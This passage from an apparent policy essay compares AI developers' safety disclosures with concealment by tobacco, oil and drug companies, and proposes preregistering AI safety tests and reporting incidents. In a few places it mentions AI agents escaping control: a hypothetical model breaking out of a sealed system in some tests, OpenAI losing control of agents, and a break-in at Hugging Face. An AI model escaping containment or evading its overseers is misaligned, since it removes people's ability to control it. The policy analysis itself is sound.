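Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given six METR staff members the access Amodei had promised in September, and compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

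The right to redact matters most for catastrophic risk. If METR found an internal memo at either company estimating a 15 per cent chance of losing control of the next model, the company might call the memo confidential. Anthropic's right to redact is narrower, which would probably make the figure harder to remove, though that depends on how the contract defines the right. A request for delay is less worrying if the evaluator can refuse, but even a month's delay could keep a warning hidden until after a model's release. OpenAI's arrangement involves more organisations, which is an advantage because one may notice a fault that another misses.

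METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it can compare how much each company lets it see and how much each removes. Readers could compare them more easily if METR marked every redaction and gave the reason, as SB 53 already requires developers to do. The comparison with bank examiners is weaker on one point, because Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators and no law requires the companies to keep them, while a bank can't dismiss examiners whose findings it dislikes.

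## Tobacco and fossil fuel companies

People who suspect AI developers of hiding what they know often compare them with cigarette and oil companies. No outside evaluators worked inside those companies, so the public learned what they had known mainly from leaks and lawsuits, often decades later. The companies' files are now the best record of businesses casting public doubt on dangers that their own scientists took seriously. AI developers have left no comparable archive, so the comparison can't prove that they are hiding anything, but the tobacco and oil files show what good evidence of concealment looks like.

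### What cigarette companies knew and said

By 1950, researchers in Britain and the United States had found that lung cancer patients were much more likely to smoke than other patients. In February 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed the research for his employer and wrote that clinical data tended to confirm the link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. That December, Ernst Wynder and colleagues reported that 44 per cent of the mice whose skin they painted with cigarette tar developed cancer. The heads of the largest cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York that month and sought help from a public relations firm, Hill & Knowlton.

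On 4 January 1954, tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. They called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business" and said they believed their products were not injurious to health. They promised to pay for research through a new committee, which later became the Council for Tobacco Research.

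Some of the signatories may have believed this in 1954, but the industry's scientists soon came to believe the opposite. In 1958 three scientists from the British tobacco industry toured American companies and research institutes, and reported that all but one of the people they met thought smoking caused lung cancer. In 1963 Addison Yeaman, the general counsel of Brown & Williamson, wrote in a private memo that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies, including Brown & Williamson, told Congress under oath that they believed nicotine was not addictive. The Justice Department investigated the executives for possible perjury but charged none of them. Even with a memo like Yeaman's, it is hard to prove what a particular executive believed 31 years later.

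A Brown & Williamson executive explained the tobacco industry's strategy in a 1969 internal proposal. "Doubt is our product," he wrote, because it was the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. Five years earlier, the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. The companies could no longer hope to disprove that conclusion, and silence would have left it unanswered, but smokers who thought experts still disagreed had an excuse to put off quitting.

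### Lawyers' control of research

The US government sued the cigarette companies in 1999 under a law written to fight organised crime. In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled against them in an opinion of more than 1,600 pages. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*, she wrote that they had "lied, misrepresented, and deceived the American public" for more than 50 years, and had suppressed research and destroyed documents.

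Much of the case concerned lawyers. In its proposed findings, the Department of Justice (2003) described a joint Committee of Counsel whose members recommended which research projects to approve, and argued that each of six companies had accepted their recommendations. This was the government's side, but Judge Kessler largely agreed. She found that lawyers had told scientists what to study and what to avoid, and had checked their papers before publication. The lawyers chose some projects to produce friendly witnesses for lawsuits.

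Tobacco companies stopped some of their own research. In 1970 R.J. Reynolds closed a laboratory where its scientists were studying how smoke damages animals' lungs, and dismissed 26 people. In the early 1980s Victor DeNoble, a researcher at Philip Morris, found that rats would press a lever to get nicotine, which suggested that it was addictive. The company made him withdraw a paper on the subject, and in 1984 it shut his laboratory.

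Kessler could name the motives because she had the companies' records. She concluded that the companies had suppressed research to protect their public position, limit their liability in lawsuits and avoid regulation, in a finding quoted in *DOJ's RICO win against tobacco* (2009). The companies had argued in Philip Morris USA's *Corrected Post-Trial Brief of Joint Defendants* (2005) that the government had not met the specific requirements of the racketeering law. An appeals court upheld Kessler's ruling in 2009, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Cigarette makers lose their appeal of landmark ruling*.

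Critics suspect that AI developers, too, stay silent partly to avoid liability and regulation. Kessler's findings show that companies have suppressed research for these reasons, so the suspicion isn't far-fetched. But establishing those motives took a great deal of evidence, and the trial came half a century after the Frank Statement.

### Liggett's safer cigarette

In the 1970s, chemists at Liggett, one of the smaller cigarette makers, developed a cigarette that might have saved some customers' lives. The cigarette, code-named XA, had palladium and magnesium nitrate added to the tobacco. Mice painted with its tar developed far fewer tumours than mice painted with ordinary tar. Liggett obtained a patent in 1977 but never sold the cigarette.

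James Mold, who helped lead Liggett's research on a safer cigarette, testified in *Cipollone v. Liggett* in 1988 that the company's lawyers had taken control of the project and collected everyone's notes after meetings. According to Mold, managers feared that selling a safer cigarette would amount to admitting that Liggett's other cigarettes caused cancer. He also said Liggett's president had told him that someone at Philip Morris had threatened to "clobber" the company if it sold the product. His account of the threat is weaker evidence because he heard about it second-hand.

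Suppose selling XA, a safer cigarette, would have earned Liggett $50 million but raised its chance of losing $1 billion in lawsuits over its older brands by ten percentage points. The added risk would increase the expected cost of those lawsuits by $100 million, so Liggett would expect to lose $50 million overall by selling XA. Announcing that XA was safer would have been evidence that Liggett's other cigarettes were more dangerous. This gave the company a reason to stay silent that is missing from Paul Milgrom's simple theory, which predicts that sellers with good news will announce it.

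Liggett had other reasons to hesitate, since palladium is expensive and nobody had shown that XA was safer for people. In 1997 Liggett admitted that smoking causes cancer, and in 2001 a sister company launched Omni, a cigarette that also contained palladium. The timing supports Mold's account, because after the admission Liggett had little to lose by implying that smoking causes cancer. But Omni sold poorly, so the commercial doubts about XA may have been genuine too.

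The admission also helped Liggett in court. CancerNetwork's *Big Tobacco Conspired to Lie About Smoking Risks* reports that Kessler exempted the company from the penalties she imposed on its competitors, because it had withdrawn from the conspiracy in 1997 and helped officials with their investigations.

An AI developer that found a way to stop models from deceiving people would face a similar choice, because by announcing the method it would admit that its existing models deceive. So far, developers have been less afraid of such admissions than Liggett was. Their model cards often advertise that a new model misbehaves less than the previous one, although customers may still be using the older model. Developers could become more reluctant to say this if victims start winning large damages over old models.

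### What ExxonMobil told scientists and newspaper readers

Exxon began serious research on global warming in the late 1970s. In 1979 employees wrote in an internal study that, according to the most widely held theory, current trends in fossil fuel use would cause "dramatic environmental effects before the year 2050". They added that the climate models were highly uncertain. In 1999 Exxon merged with Mobil, which had been running advertisements that cast doubt on the science.

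Supran and Oreskes (2017), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, compared what the companies wrote for different audiences. They gathered 187 documents, including 36 advertorials (paid advertisements written like opinion articles) from the New York Times. For each document, they recorded whether it acknowledged that climate change was real and caused by people, expressed doubt, did both, or took no position.

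| Kind of document | Number | Taking a position | Of those, acknowledging human-caused warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal documents | 32 | 20 | 80 per cent |
| Peer-reviewed publications | 72 | 47 | 83 per cent |
| Other publications | 47 | 35 | 66 per cent |
| Advertorials | 36 | 26 | 12 per cent |

Of the 26 advertorials that took a position, 21 expressed only doubt. Nine of these ran in 1997, when governments negotiated the Kyoto Protocol to limit emissions. In one, Mobil called the science "too uncertain to mandate a plan of action that could plunge economies into turmoil". The IPCC, the UN's panel of climate experts, had concluded two years earlier that people were affecting the climate.

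The figure of 80 per cent for internal documents depends on Supran and Oreskes's decision not to count doubts that were reasonable at the time. They excused doubt about whether the planet was warming until 1990, and doubt about whether people were causing it until 1995. Without this allowance, three of 18 internal documents (17 per cent) acknowledge human-caused warming without reservation, while 11 both acknowledge it and express doubt.

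The allowance is fair, since nobody could yet detect the warming with confidence in 1982. The scientists who wrote the internal documents expected warming but were unsure when they would detect it, and they were not hiding a settled fact. The advertorials presented only the doubts, mostly after the main reasons for them had gone.

ExxonMobil's scientists also forecast global warming well. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) identifies 16 temperature projections in 12 documents that they wrote between 1977 and 2003. On average, the scientists expected 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as academic and government researchers did. Between 63 and 83 per cent of the projections matched the warming that followed, depending on whether one counts every projection or every graph, and whether one corrects for differences between the expected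 and actual build-up of greenhouse gases.

Supran and colleagues also scored the projections on a scale where 100 per cent means perfect agreement with the temperature record and zero means no better than predicting no change. The company's own models averaged 72 per cent. The NASA scientist James Hansen presented three scenarios to Congress in 1988, in testimony that made global warming front-page news. Those scenarios scored between 38 and 66 per cent.

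In 2000 Lee Raymond, ExxonMobil's chief executive, wrote that scientists did not understand the climate well enough to make reasonable predictions. The company's own scientists had been making such predictions for two decades. Their forecasts turned out to be right, but that doesn't prove that executives knew they were right, since they could have doubted their own scientists. Independent researchers had reached much the same result, however, and it would have been harder for Raymond to dismiss both sets of forecasts.

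### Strategic silence and "risk" in ExxonMobil's advertising

ExxonMobil mostly spread doubt, but its advertorials also left out the danger of "stranded assets", oil and gas that companies own but might be unable to sell if governments limited emissions. Supran and Oreskes found 24 documents that discussed this danger, some with figures, but no advertorials that did. This omission is the part of the record closest to strategic silence. However, Supran and Oreskes did not examine shareholder reports, so investors may have read about the danger there.

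The documents give some evidence of motive. *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* (Supran and Oreskes, 2020) quotes a 1983 status report in which Mobil staff cautioned that "restrictions on fossil fuel and land use might be established" if the greenhouse effect became an urgent national concern. This shows Mobil understood that public alarm could lead to restrictions on its business. The report is not an instruction to mislead anyone, but Mobil's 1997 advertorials openly opposed the restrictions that governments were negotiating in Kyoto.

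ExxonMobil's advertising changed after 2004. In a 2020 addendum, Supran and Oreskes examined 15 later advertorials that acknowledged or partly acknowledged human-caused warming. Of these, 14 did so only by implication, usually by discussing energy efficiency. Thirteen of the 15 used the word "risk". *Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications* (Supran and Oreskes, 2021) argues that the company used this word, and talk of consumers' "demand" for energy, to play down its own role.

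AI executives' vague acknowledgements sound similar. Sam Altman's statement that dealing with AI's dangers "could go very wrong" is no more specific about cause, odds or timing than ExxonMobil's phrase "the risk of climate change". But by 2007 warming was an established fact, so calling it a risk understated what scientists knew. An AI catastrophe is a risk rather than an established fact, so Altman's wording would be misleading only if he thought a catastrophe much more likely than he let on.

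### ExxonMobil's reply

ExxonMobil denied that it had suppressed climate research and pointed to more than 50 peer-reviewed papers by its scientists. Supran and Oreskes agreed that the company's scientific publications had reflected what researchers knew at the time, but objected to what it told the wider public.

In October 2020, Vijay Swarup, a vice president of ExxonMobil, published a formal criticism of the 2017 study in the same journal. Inside Climate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research* described it as part of an effort to discredit the researchers. Swarup objected that they had read less than 3 per cent of the available advertorials and had blurred the difference between Exxon and Mobil. He also cited a critical review by Kimberly Neuendorf, an expert on the method they had used.

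Supran and Oreskes replied that most of the other advertorials had nothing to do with climate change. They then searched much more widely and collected 1,448 advertisements. The result was somewhat weaker in this larger sample but still held. For 1989 to 2004, the years their first study covered, 72 per cent of the advertisements that took a position expressed doubt, down from 81 per cent in the first study. Over all years, the share was 51 per cent.

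Swarup's objection about the two companies was stronger. Most of the internal documents in the 2017 study came from Exxon, but many of the advertorials came from Mobil before the merger, and Mobil couldn't have contradicted research it had never seen. The 1983 report largely answers this objection, because Mobil's staff wrote in it that doubling carbon dioxide could raise temperatures by 1.7 to 3.3°C and might flood coastal cities. ExxonMobil also continued to publish doubts after the merger, when it owned both companies' research.

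Both sides had interests in the dispute. ExxonMobil had hired Neuendorf to write her review for its defence against lawsuits, and Swarup did not mention this. Supran and Oreskes had given expert help in some of the lawsuits against oil companies, and the Rockefeller Family Fund had partly funded their first study. The main figures are still easy to check because Supran and Oreskes published quotations for every document they classified.

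### The climate cases in court

New York lost a lawsuit accusing ExxonMobil of misleading investors between 2013 and 2016 about how it accounted for the cost of future climate rules. One team at the company estimated what those rules would cost the whole economy, to forecast demand for oil. Another estimated what emissions would cost individual projects. New York argued that ExxonMobil had let investors think it applied the economy-wide figures, which were public and higher, to its own investments.

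In *People v Exxon Mobil Corp* (Ostrager, 2019), the judge found after a 12-day trial that the state had not proved any material misstatement. There was no evidence that the reports in question had affected ExxonMobil's share price when the company published them. He stressed that it was "a securities fraud case, not a climate change case" and that he was not absolving the company of responsibility for climate change. The verdict therefore does not resolve questions about the advertorials of the 1990s.

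Ostrager's ruling matters to anyone who hopes to detect deception by comparing an AI developer's public and private risk estimates. A company might publish a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe from AI in general and use 1 per cent when deciding whether to release its next model. Both figures could be honest, because they are estimates of different risks. To show deception, an investigator would have to find two differing estimates of the same danger over the same period.

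Cities, counties and states have brought many other cases, and one has reached the US Supreme Court. In that case, the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and Suncor, a Canadian oil company, for the local costs of climate change. The City of Boulder's *Colorado Supreme Court Advances Historic Boulder Climate Accountability Case* describes the suit as seeking to hold the companies responsible for concealing the dangers of their products. The plaintiffs rely on nuisance, trespass, unjust enrichment and consumer protection law, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Suncor Energy (U.S.A.) Inc. v. County Commissioners of Boulder County*.

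Colorado's highest court allowed the case to continue in 2025, and the companies appealed. In *Suncor Energy, Inc. v. Commissioners of Boulder County* (2026), the Supreme Court is considering whether federal law rules out such state claims about emissions that cross borders, and whether it has the power to hear the case at this stage. The court heard arguments on 5 October 2026 without Justice Samuel Alito. The Trump administration wanted it to end the lawsuit, as reported in *Supreme Court hears Boulder climate case as Trump administration urges court to kill it* (Thakore and Kim, 2026).

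More than two dozen similar claims may depend on the ruling, according to *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* (Kusnetz, 2026). The Court normally decides its cases by early July. A win for the oil companies would mean that states can't use these laws against them, but it wouldn't show that the companies were honest.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI also relies on public nuisance and consumer protection law. A ruling against Boulder might not affect it directly, since the attack on Hugging Face did not involve emissions that mix in the atmosphere. But other developers could cite the ruling if states sued them for damage that AI caused worldwide.

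### How well the comparison fits AI

The evidence for an AI catastrophe is closer to the evidence for global warming in about 1980 than to the evidence about smoking in 1969. In 1980 Exxon's scientists had an explanation and a forecast, but no confirmed sign of warming. AI researchers can also explain how people might lose control, and they can point to early failures such as the break-in at Hugging Face. However, climate scientists could calculate the expected warming from known physics. In 1982 Exxon's best estimate was that doubling carbon dioxide would cause 1.3 to 3.1°C of warming, and leading research institutions expected 1.5 to 4.5°C. By contrast, published estimates of p(doom), the probability of an AI catastrophe, range from almost zero to 99.99 per cent.

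Critics should therefore give AI executives the same allowance that Supran and Oreskes gave Exxon. If doubt about warming was reasonable until 1990, Arthur Mensch of Mistral can reasonably doubt that AI threatens humanity today. His doubts would become harder to excuse if a body like the IPCC concluded that they were wrong.

Smokers were already dying when the cigarette companies published the Frank Statement, whereas an AI catastrophe has not happened. Silence about AI is therefore easier to excuse and harder to expose. Sick smokers and the states that paid for their treatment could sue, and their lawsuits made the companies' internal documents public. If an AI catastrophe came without many smaller disasters first, there would be no time for such lawsuits, and the public would have to learn what developers believe in some other way.

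Cigarette and oil companies mainly denied the danger or spread doubt about it, because independent scientists kept publishing evidence that the companies wanted to counter. AI developers control much more of the evidence. Outsiders can measure sea temperatures without Exxon's permission, but they can't test a model that a developer has not released or shown them. A developer with bad results may therefore only need to keep quiet, without having to dispute outside evidence as Philip Morris did.

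The comparison is weakest on what the companies privately believed. Yeaman's memo and Mobil's status report show what people inside those companies wrote for each other. Nobody has produced a comparable document from an AI developer about catastrophic risk. Jacob Coxon quoted no private remarks, and the OpenAI emails released so far show no alarm that the company hid from the public.

AI executives also differ from tobacco and oil executives in having said publicly that their products might end humanity. Amodei told the Security Council that AI could endanger humanity, and Altman signed a statement on extinction though no court or regulator had forced him to. Executives at R.J. Reynolds and Exxon never asked the world to slow production of cigarettes or oil because of the danger. Anyone who accuses Anthropic or OpenAI of behaving like a tobacco company has to explain why their leaders would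 volunteer such a damaging claim about their own products.

One possible explanation is that a company can admit a danger and still profit. In 1999 Philip Morris acknowledged on its website the overwhelming medical consensus that smoking causes cancer. It later supported a law, passed in 2009, that let the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco. Competitors called the law the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", because limits on advertising would make it harder for them to win customers from the leading brand. People who think Anthropic wants regulation that would protect its lead make much the same argument.

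Philip Morris changed its position after its internal documents became public and it agreed to pay the states billions of dollars. Altman and Amodei, by contrast, warned of extinction when few people outside the industry were asking them to.

### Which companies fit it best

The comparison with tobacco fits injuries to ChatGPT users better than it fits catastrophic risk. The victims are customers, the harm has already occurred, and plaintiffs allege that OpenAI ignored or suppressed internal warnings. No court has yet decided whether those allegations are true. If documents from discovery confirm them, the cases will resemble the case against the cigarette makers in the most important ways.

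California accuses OpenAI of reassuring the public about its monitoring when the company's own records gave reason for concern. The ExxonMobil studies make a similar charge against the oil company. But OpenAI told the attorney general after the attack how often it had lost control of agents, whereas the cigarette companies fought for decades to keep their files closed.

The reviews of research at Google DeepMind and OpenAI somewhat resemble the control that cigarette companies' lawyers had over science. But neither company appears to have let lawyers choose its research projects, and both publish a lot of safety research that makes their models look bad.

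Like ExxonMobil, Alphabet tells different audiences different things about risk, but its franker message goes to the public. ExxonMobil's scientists wrote openly about climate change in journals that few people read, while its advertisements reassured the public. Demis Hassabis warns the public about AI, but Alphabet tells its shareholders little about the danger. However, Alphabet has not run advertisements contradicting him.

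Meta under Yann LeCun came closer to the oil companies' public position because he dismissed fears of catastrophe outright, though he seems to have believed what he said. Anthropic fits the comparison worst because it has described the danger to the public, governments and investors. The main complaint against it is that it builds the technology anyway.

### What scholars have made of the comparison

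Seth Baum's 2018 article *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* describes how cigarette companies used doubt about science to protect their profits, and how others later did the same over global warming. Baum, who studies global catastrophic risks, thought AI companies could also promote doubt in the same way, about whether superintelligence is possible or dangerous. But he judged that most of the scepticism at the time was honest intellectual debate.

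Baum, writing before ChatGPT, expected companies to play down the danger. He did not predict that the companies that went on to lead the field would raise the alarm themselves. Developers that have said little so far could still act as he expected. If a government proposed a costly limit on training, they might find it useful to fund research that casts doubt on the need for the limit.

In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared how tobacco companies and large technology companies dealt with universities. Cigarette companies had paid for academic research to improve their image, influence which questions scientists asked, and find scholars who would speak for them. The Abdallas argued that large technology companies were using similar methods. They found that more than half of the computer scientists whose funding they could trace at four leading universities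 had received money from these companies.

The Abdallas' comparison points to a practical problem in judging catastrophic risk, although they were concerned with the ethics of AI in general, not with extinction. The Surgeon General could rely on many doctors who had no ties to the cigarette companies, but a government that wants a second opinion on a frontier developer's claims may struggle to find experts who have never taken the industry's money. Funding doesn't prove that a scholar's conclusions are biased, and technology companies have ordinary reasons to pay for computer science.

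## Drug companies and compulsory disclosure

Cigarette companies could keep their research to themselves, but a drug company must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of its trials, including the failed ones, before it can sell a new drug in the United States. For decades, however, drug companies could largely choose which results doctors and patients saw.

### Antidepressant trials that doctors never saw

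*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared what the FDA knew about antidepressant trials with what medical journals published. The researchers obtained the agency's reviews of 12 antidepressants, which covered 74 trials and 12,564 patients. The companies had registered each trial with the FDA and stated in advance how they would measure success, so they could not hide a failure from the agency or change the measure afterwards. The researchers then searched for a journal article on each trial and, if they found none, asked the manufacturer.

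| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive despite the FDA | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

Twenty-three trials (31 per cent), involving 3,449 patients, went unpublished. The FDA had judged 51 per cent of all 74 trials positive. In the published articles, 48 of 51 trials (94 per cent) looked positive.

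In 11 of those 48, the drug had failed on the main measure the company had agreed with the FDA, and the article highlighted a more favourable result instead. Nine of the 11 articles did not mention the failed measure. The journals therefore made the drugs look about a third more effective than the full set of trials did, and for individual drugs the exaggeration ranged from 11 to 69 per cent. Every drug still worked better than a placebo, so doctors were right that the drugs worked but overestimated how well.

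Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had withheld the failed trials or journal editors had rejected them as dull. Their figures prove that publication was selective, but showing that a company was strategically silent would require evidence of its intent.

### Study 329

Such evidence exists for paroxetine, an antidepressant sold in the United States as Paxil. In the 1990s its maker, now part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), tested it on depressed adolescents in Study 329, giving 275 of them paroxetine, an older antidepressant or a placebo for eight weeks. GSK's internal report, *A Multi-center, Double-blind, Placebo Controlled Study of Paroxetine and Imipramine in Adolescents* (November 1998), showed that paroxetine had not beaten the placebo on either of the two main measures. Yet a 2001 journal article on the trial called the drug "generally well tolerated and effective".

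A second trial, described in GSK's *A Double-blind, Multicentre Placebo Controlled Study of Paroxetine in Adolescents* (1998), ran at 33 centres in ten countries and ended in May 1998. It also failed to show a benefit, and no journal published it until 2006.

In June 2004, New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued GSK. His *Complaint* accused the company of "repeated and persistent fraud" for concealing what it knew about Paxil's safety and effectiveness. According to CBS News' *NY State Sues Drug Giant*, Spitzer alleged that GSK had suppressed four studies that failed to show the drug worked in children and adolescents. Agovino, in *N.Y. Sues GlaxoSmithKline Over Paxil*, reported that these studies also suggested a possible increase in suicidal thinking and acts.

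GSK replied that it had acted responsibly and had given its paediatric studies to regulators. The second claim may well be true, but Spitzer's complaint was about what the company told doctors. GSK settled that August for $2.5 million, still calling the charges unfounded. It also agreed to post the results of all its trials conducted after 27 December 2000, according to Psychiatric News' *GSK to Post All Study Results On Web Site* (2004).

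In 2012 GSK pleaded guilty to federal charges that included promoting Paxil for patients under 18, and paid $3 billion to resolve cases about several drugs. The U.S. Department of Justice alleged that the company had helped to prepare and distribute a misleading article about one failed trial and had not made data from two others available. GSK's chief executive expressed regret and said the conduct came from a different era. The company also admitted failing to give the FDA some safety data on Avandia, a diabetes drug.

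GSK had evidence and an occasion to speak, but chose to say something else for commercial reasons. In an internal document from the late 1990s, staff planned to "manage the dissemination" of the trial data to minimise harm to the business. They thought it would be "commercially unacceptable" to state that the drug had not been shown to work in adolescents, because this would damage the drug's image.

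Disclosure later helped to correct the record. In 2015 independent researchers used the company's records to reanalyse Study 329. They found that paroxetine had no benefit, and that patients taking it had more suicidal thinking and behaviour than the 2001 article had reported.

### Vioxx

Turner and colleagues studied effectiveness, but they mentioned the painkiller Vioxx as a case of selective publication about safety. Merck began selling Vioxx in 1999 as easier on the stomach than older painkillers. To prove this, it ran a trial called VIGOR, in which about 8,000 patients took either Vioxx or naproxen. Those on Vioxx had fewer serious stomach problems but at least four times as many heart attacks. Merck explained the difference by saying that naproxen protects the heart. VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not show whether naproxen was protecting patients or Vioxx was harming them.

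VIGOR, published in the New England Journal of Medicine in November 2000, listed 17 of the 20 heart attacks among the Vioxx patients. In December 2005 the journal's editors published an "expression of concern", because at least two of the authors had known about the other three heart attacks months before publication. Merck replied that the three had occurred after a cut-off date set in advance, and that it had reported them to the FDA. The editors objected that the cut-off for heart problems came a month earlier than the one for stomach problems, where Vioxx did well.

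In September 2001, the FDA sent Merck a warning letter accusing it of a promotional campaign for Vioxx that "minimizes the potentially serious cardiovascular findings" of the VIGOR trial. Merck had issued a press release claiming that the drug had a "favorable cardiovascular safety profile", which the FDA called "simply incomprehensible".

The FDA may not have had complete information either. In 2008 Bruce Psaty and Richard Kronmal, who had both worked as experts for people suing Merck, described two trials of Vioxx in patients with Alzheimer's disease or memory problems. In an internal analysis from April 2001, Merck had counted 34 deaths among patients on Vioxx and 12 among those on placebo. Three months later it gave the FDA an analysis restricted to deaths during or soon after treatment, which showed 29 and 17. Merck disputed their account. Both counts can be accurate because they cover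 different periods, so it matters who chooses the method and when.

In September 2004 another trial, this time against a placebo, showed that Vioxx roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Merck withdrew the drug, and its shares fell by 27 per cent in a day. In 2007 the company agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the lawsuits, without admitting fault.

Merck had strong financial reasons to play down the danger, since Vioxx brought in about $2.5 billion a year and competed with Pfizer's Celebrex. But its executives may also have believed the theory about naproxen. They kept running trials that could prove them wrong, and they stopped selling the drug when one did. Merck's conduct looks more like motivated reasoning than GSK's does, although a company can promote a theory in a press release without firmly believing it. An AI executive who reads every ambiguous test result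 as good news might behave the same way.

### Registration, results and side effects

Governments and journals responded by taking some of these choices away from companies. They began with registration, which requires a company to publicly record a trial's design and main outcome at the start. This makes it harder to hide the trial or to switch later to an outcome that looks better. Suppose a drug does nothing, and a trial measures ten unrelated outcomes, each with a 5 per cent chance of looking favourable by luck. The chance that at least one looks favourable is about 40 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If the company has to name its main outcome in advance, that outcome has only a 5 per cent chance of looking favourable.

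The US government opened a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but companies were slow to use it. In 2004 the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance. The following year, registrations rose by 73 per cent in five months.

Registration shows that a trial exists but not what its results were. A 2007 US law therefore made registration compulsory for many trials and required those responsible to post the results on ClinicalTrials.gov. They have a year after the last patient is examined for the main outcome, with extensions for some unapproved products. A trial's sponsor, the company or institution in charge of it, can be fined more than $10,000 a day for missing the deadline. A rule settling which trials the law covers did not take effect until 2017.

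Companies also have to report what happens after a drug goes on sale. A US manufacturer that learns of a serious and unexpected side effect must tell the FDA within 15 days, even if it doubts that the drug was the cause. Doctors and patients can also send in reports, and the public can search the resulting database. These reports are best at revealing rare and peculiar injuries, and much worse at revealing a danger like the heart attacks caused by Vioxx, because many older people have heart attacks anyway. Trials with a comparison group were needed to expose that danger.

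### Whether the rules worked

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the 2008 study with 30 trials of four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA had judged 15 of the trials positive, and journals had reported all of these accurately. Journals had accurately reported seven of the other 15, or 47 per cent, up from 11 per cent for the older drugs. Six remained unpublished, and two had appeared only in a combined article that made them look positive. Journal articles exaggerated the effects of the newer drugs about half as much as they had for the older ones.

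The researchers thought the new rules had played a major role, but noted that lawsuits and bad publicity might have produced much of the improvement without them. Their list of 30 trials gives a public registry number for 22. All 22 appeared in a journal in some form, compared with two of the eight without a number. This pattern would be expected if registration encourages publication, but the unregistered trials may have been older, from a time when companies disclosed less.

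Compliance with the duty to post results was much worse. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked all 4,209 trials they could identify as due by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results for 41 per cent on time and for 64 per cent in total, leaving 1,523 trials with no results. Drug and device companies did better than universities and hospitals. The US government did worst, meeting the deadline for only 31 per cent of its trials.

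DeVito and colleagues estimated that the FDA could have collected more than $4 billion in fines, and found no sign that it had collected any. The agency told them it preferred voluntary compliance, and it did not issue its first formal notice of a violation until 2021. But the three researchers could still count the missing results and name the sponsors responsible, because the registry showed them which trials to look for.

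### Registering AI evaluations

An AI developer could similarly register a safety test before running it. The entry would name the model, the question, the number of runs, what counts as a failure, and what the company will do if the model fails. The developer would then have to post the result, even if it never released the model.

Suppose a company runs 20 tests of whether its new model will break out of a sealed computer system, and the model breaks out in six. At present the company can describe the other 14 and leave those six out. With a registry of tests, outsiders would see 20 entries but only 14 results, and would ask about the rest. The company could no longer appear to have run only 14 tests.

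Several recent proposals would move in this direction. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues write that AI developers have the same kind of incentive to report good results as drug companies. They complain that the largest developers' model cards give very little information about why the company chose its tests, or whether other tests went unreported. Under their protocol, evaluators register a plan and must explain any change they make to it.

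*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) calls preregistration "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. Preregistration matters because, in the paper's experiments, the choice of scoring method alone could create or reverse an apparent safety finding. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that outside auditors fix their questions, measures and criteria before they know the results. It may be easiest to start with auditors, because evaluators such as METR already work inside Anthropic and OpenAI. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a counterpart to results reporting, is a proposed standard for what developers should disclose about tests for chemical and biological dangers.

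All of these are voluntary. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) proposes that journals and conferences encourage or require registration, much as the medical editors did in 2004. A drug company needs respected journals to persuade doctors, but an AI developer can publish a model card on its own website and sell the model the same day.

The FDA can also refuse to approve a drug, which is why companies gave it their failed trials and why Turner and colleagues had a complete list to compare with the journals. AI developers generally need no such approval. SB 53 and the EU code oblige them to share some assessments, but no regulator has a full record of their tests, so a researcher who wanted to repeat the antidepressant study on AI would have nothing to compare the model cards with.

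A public registry would also have drawbacks. A detailed plan for testing whether a model can help make a virus might itself be dangerous, and future models might learn about the tests from it. Developers could avoid both problems by depositing a sealed, dated copy with a regulator and opening the safe parts later. Because AI developers run far more tests than drug companies run trials, a sensible rule might cover only the tests a company relies on when deciding whether to train, use or release a model.

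### Reporting AI incidents

The closest AI equivalent of a side effect is an incident such as the break-in at Hugging Face. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, proposed a reporting system for AI modelled partly on those for drugs and vaccines. One advantage is that officials need not predict every kind of harm. The report also warned that companies often fail to report even when the law requires it, and suggested legal protection for those that do.

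California and New York have since passed reporting laws, but *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes both as narrow because they apply to only a handful of developers and only the most serious events. A rule like the one for drugs would cover more. OpenAI took 29 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, two weeks longer than a 15-day deadline would have allowed.

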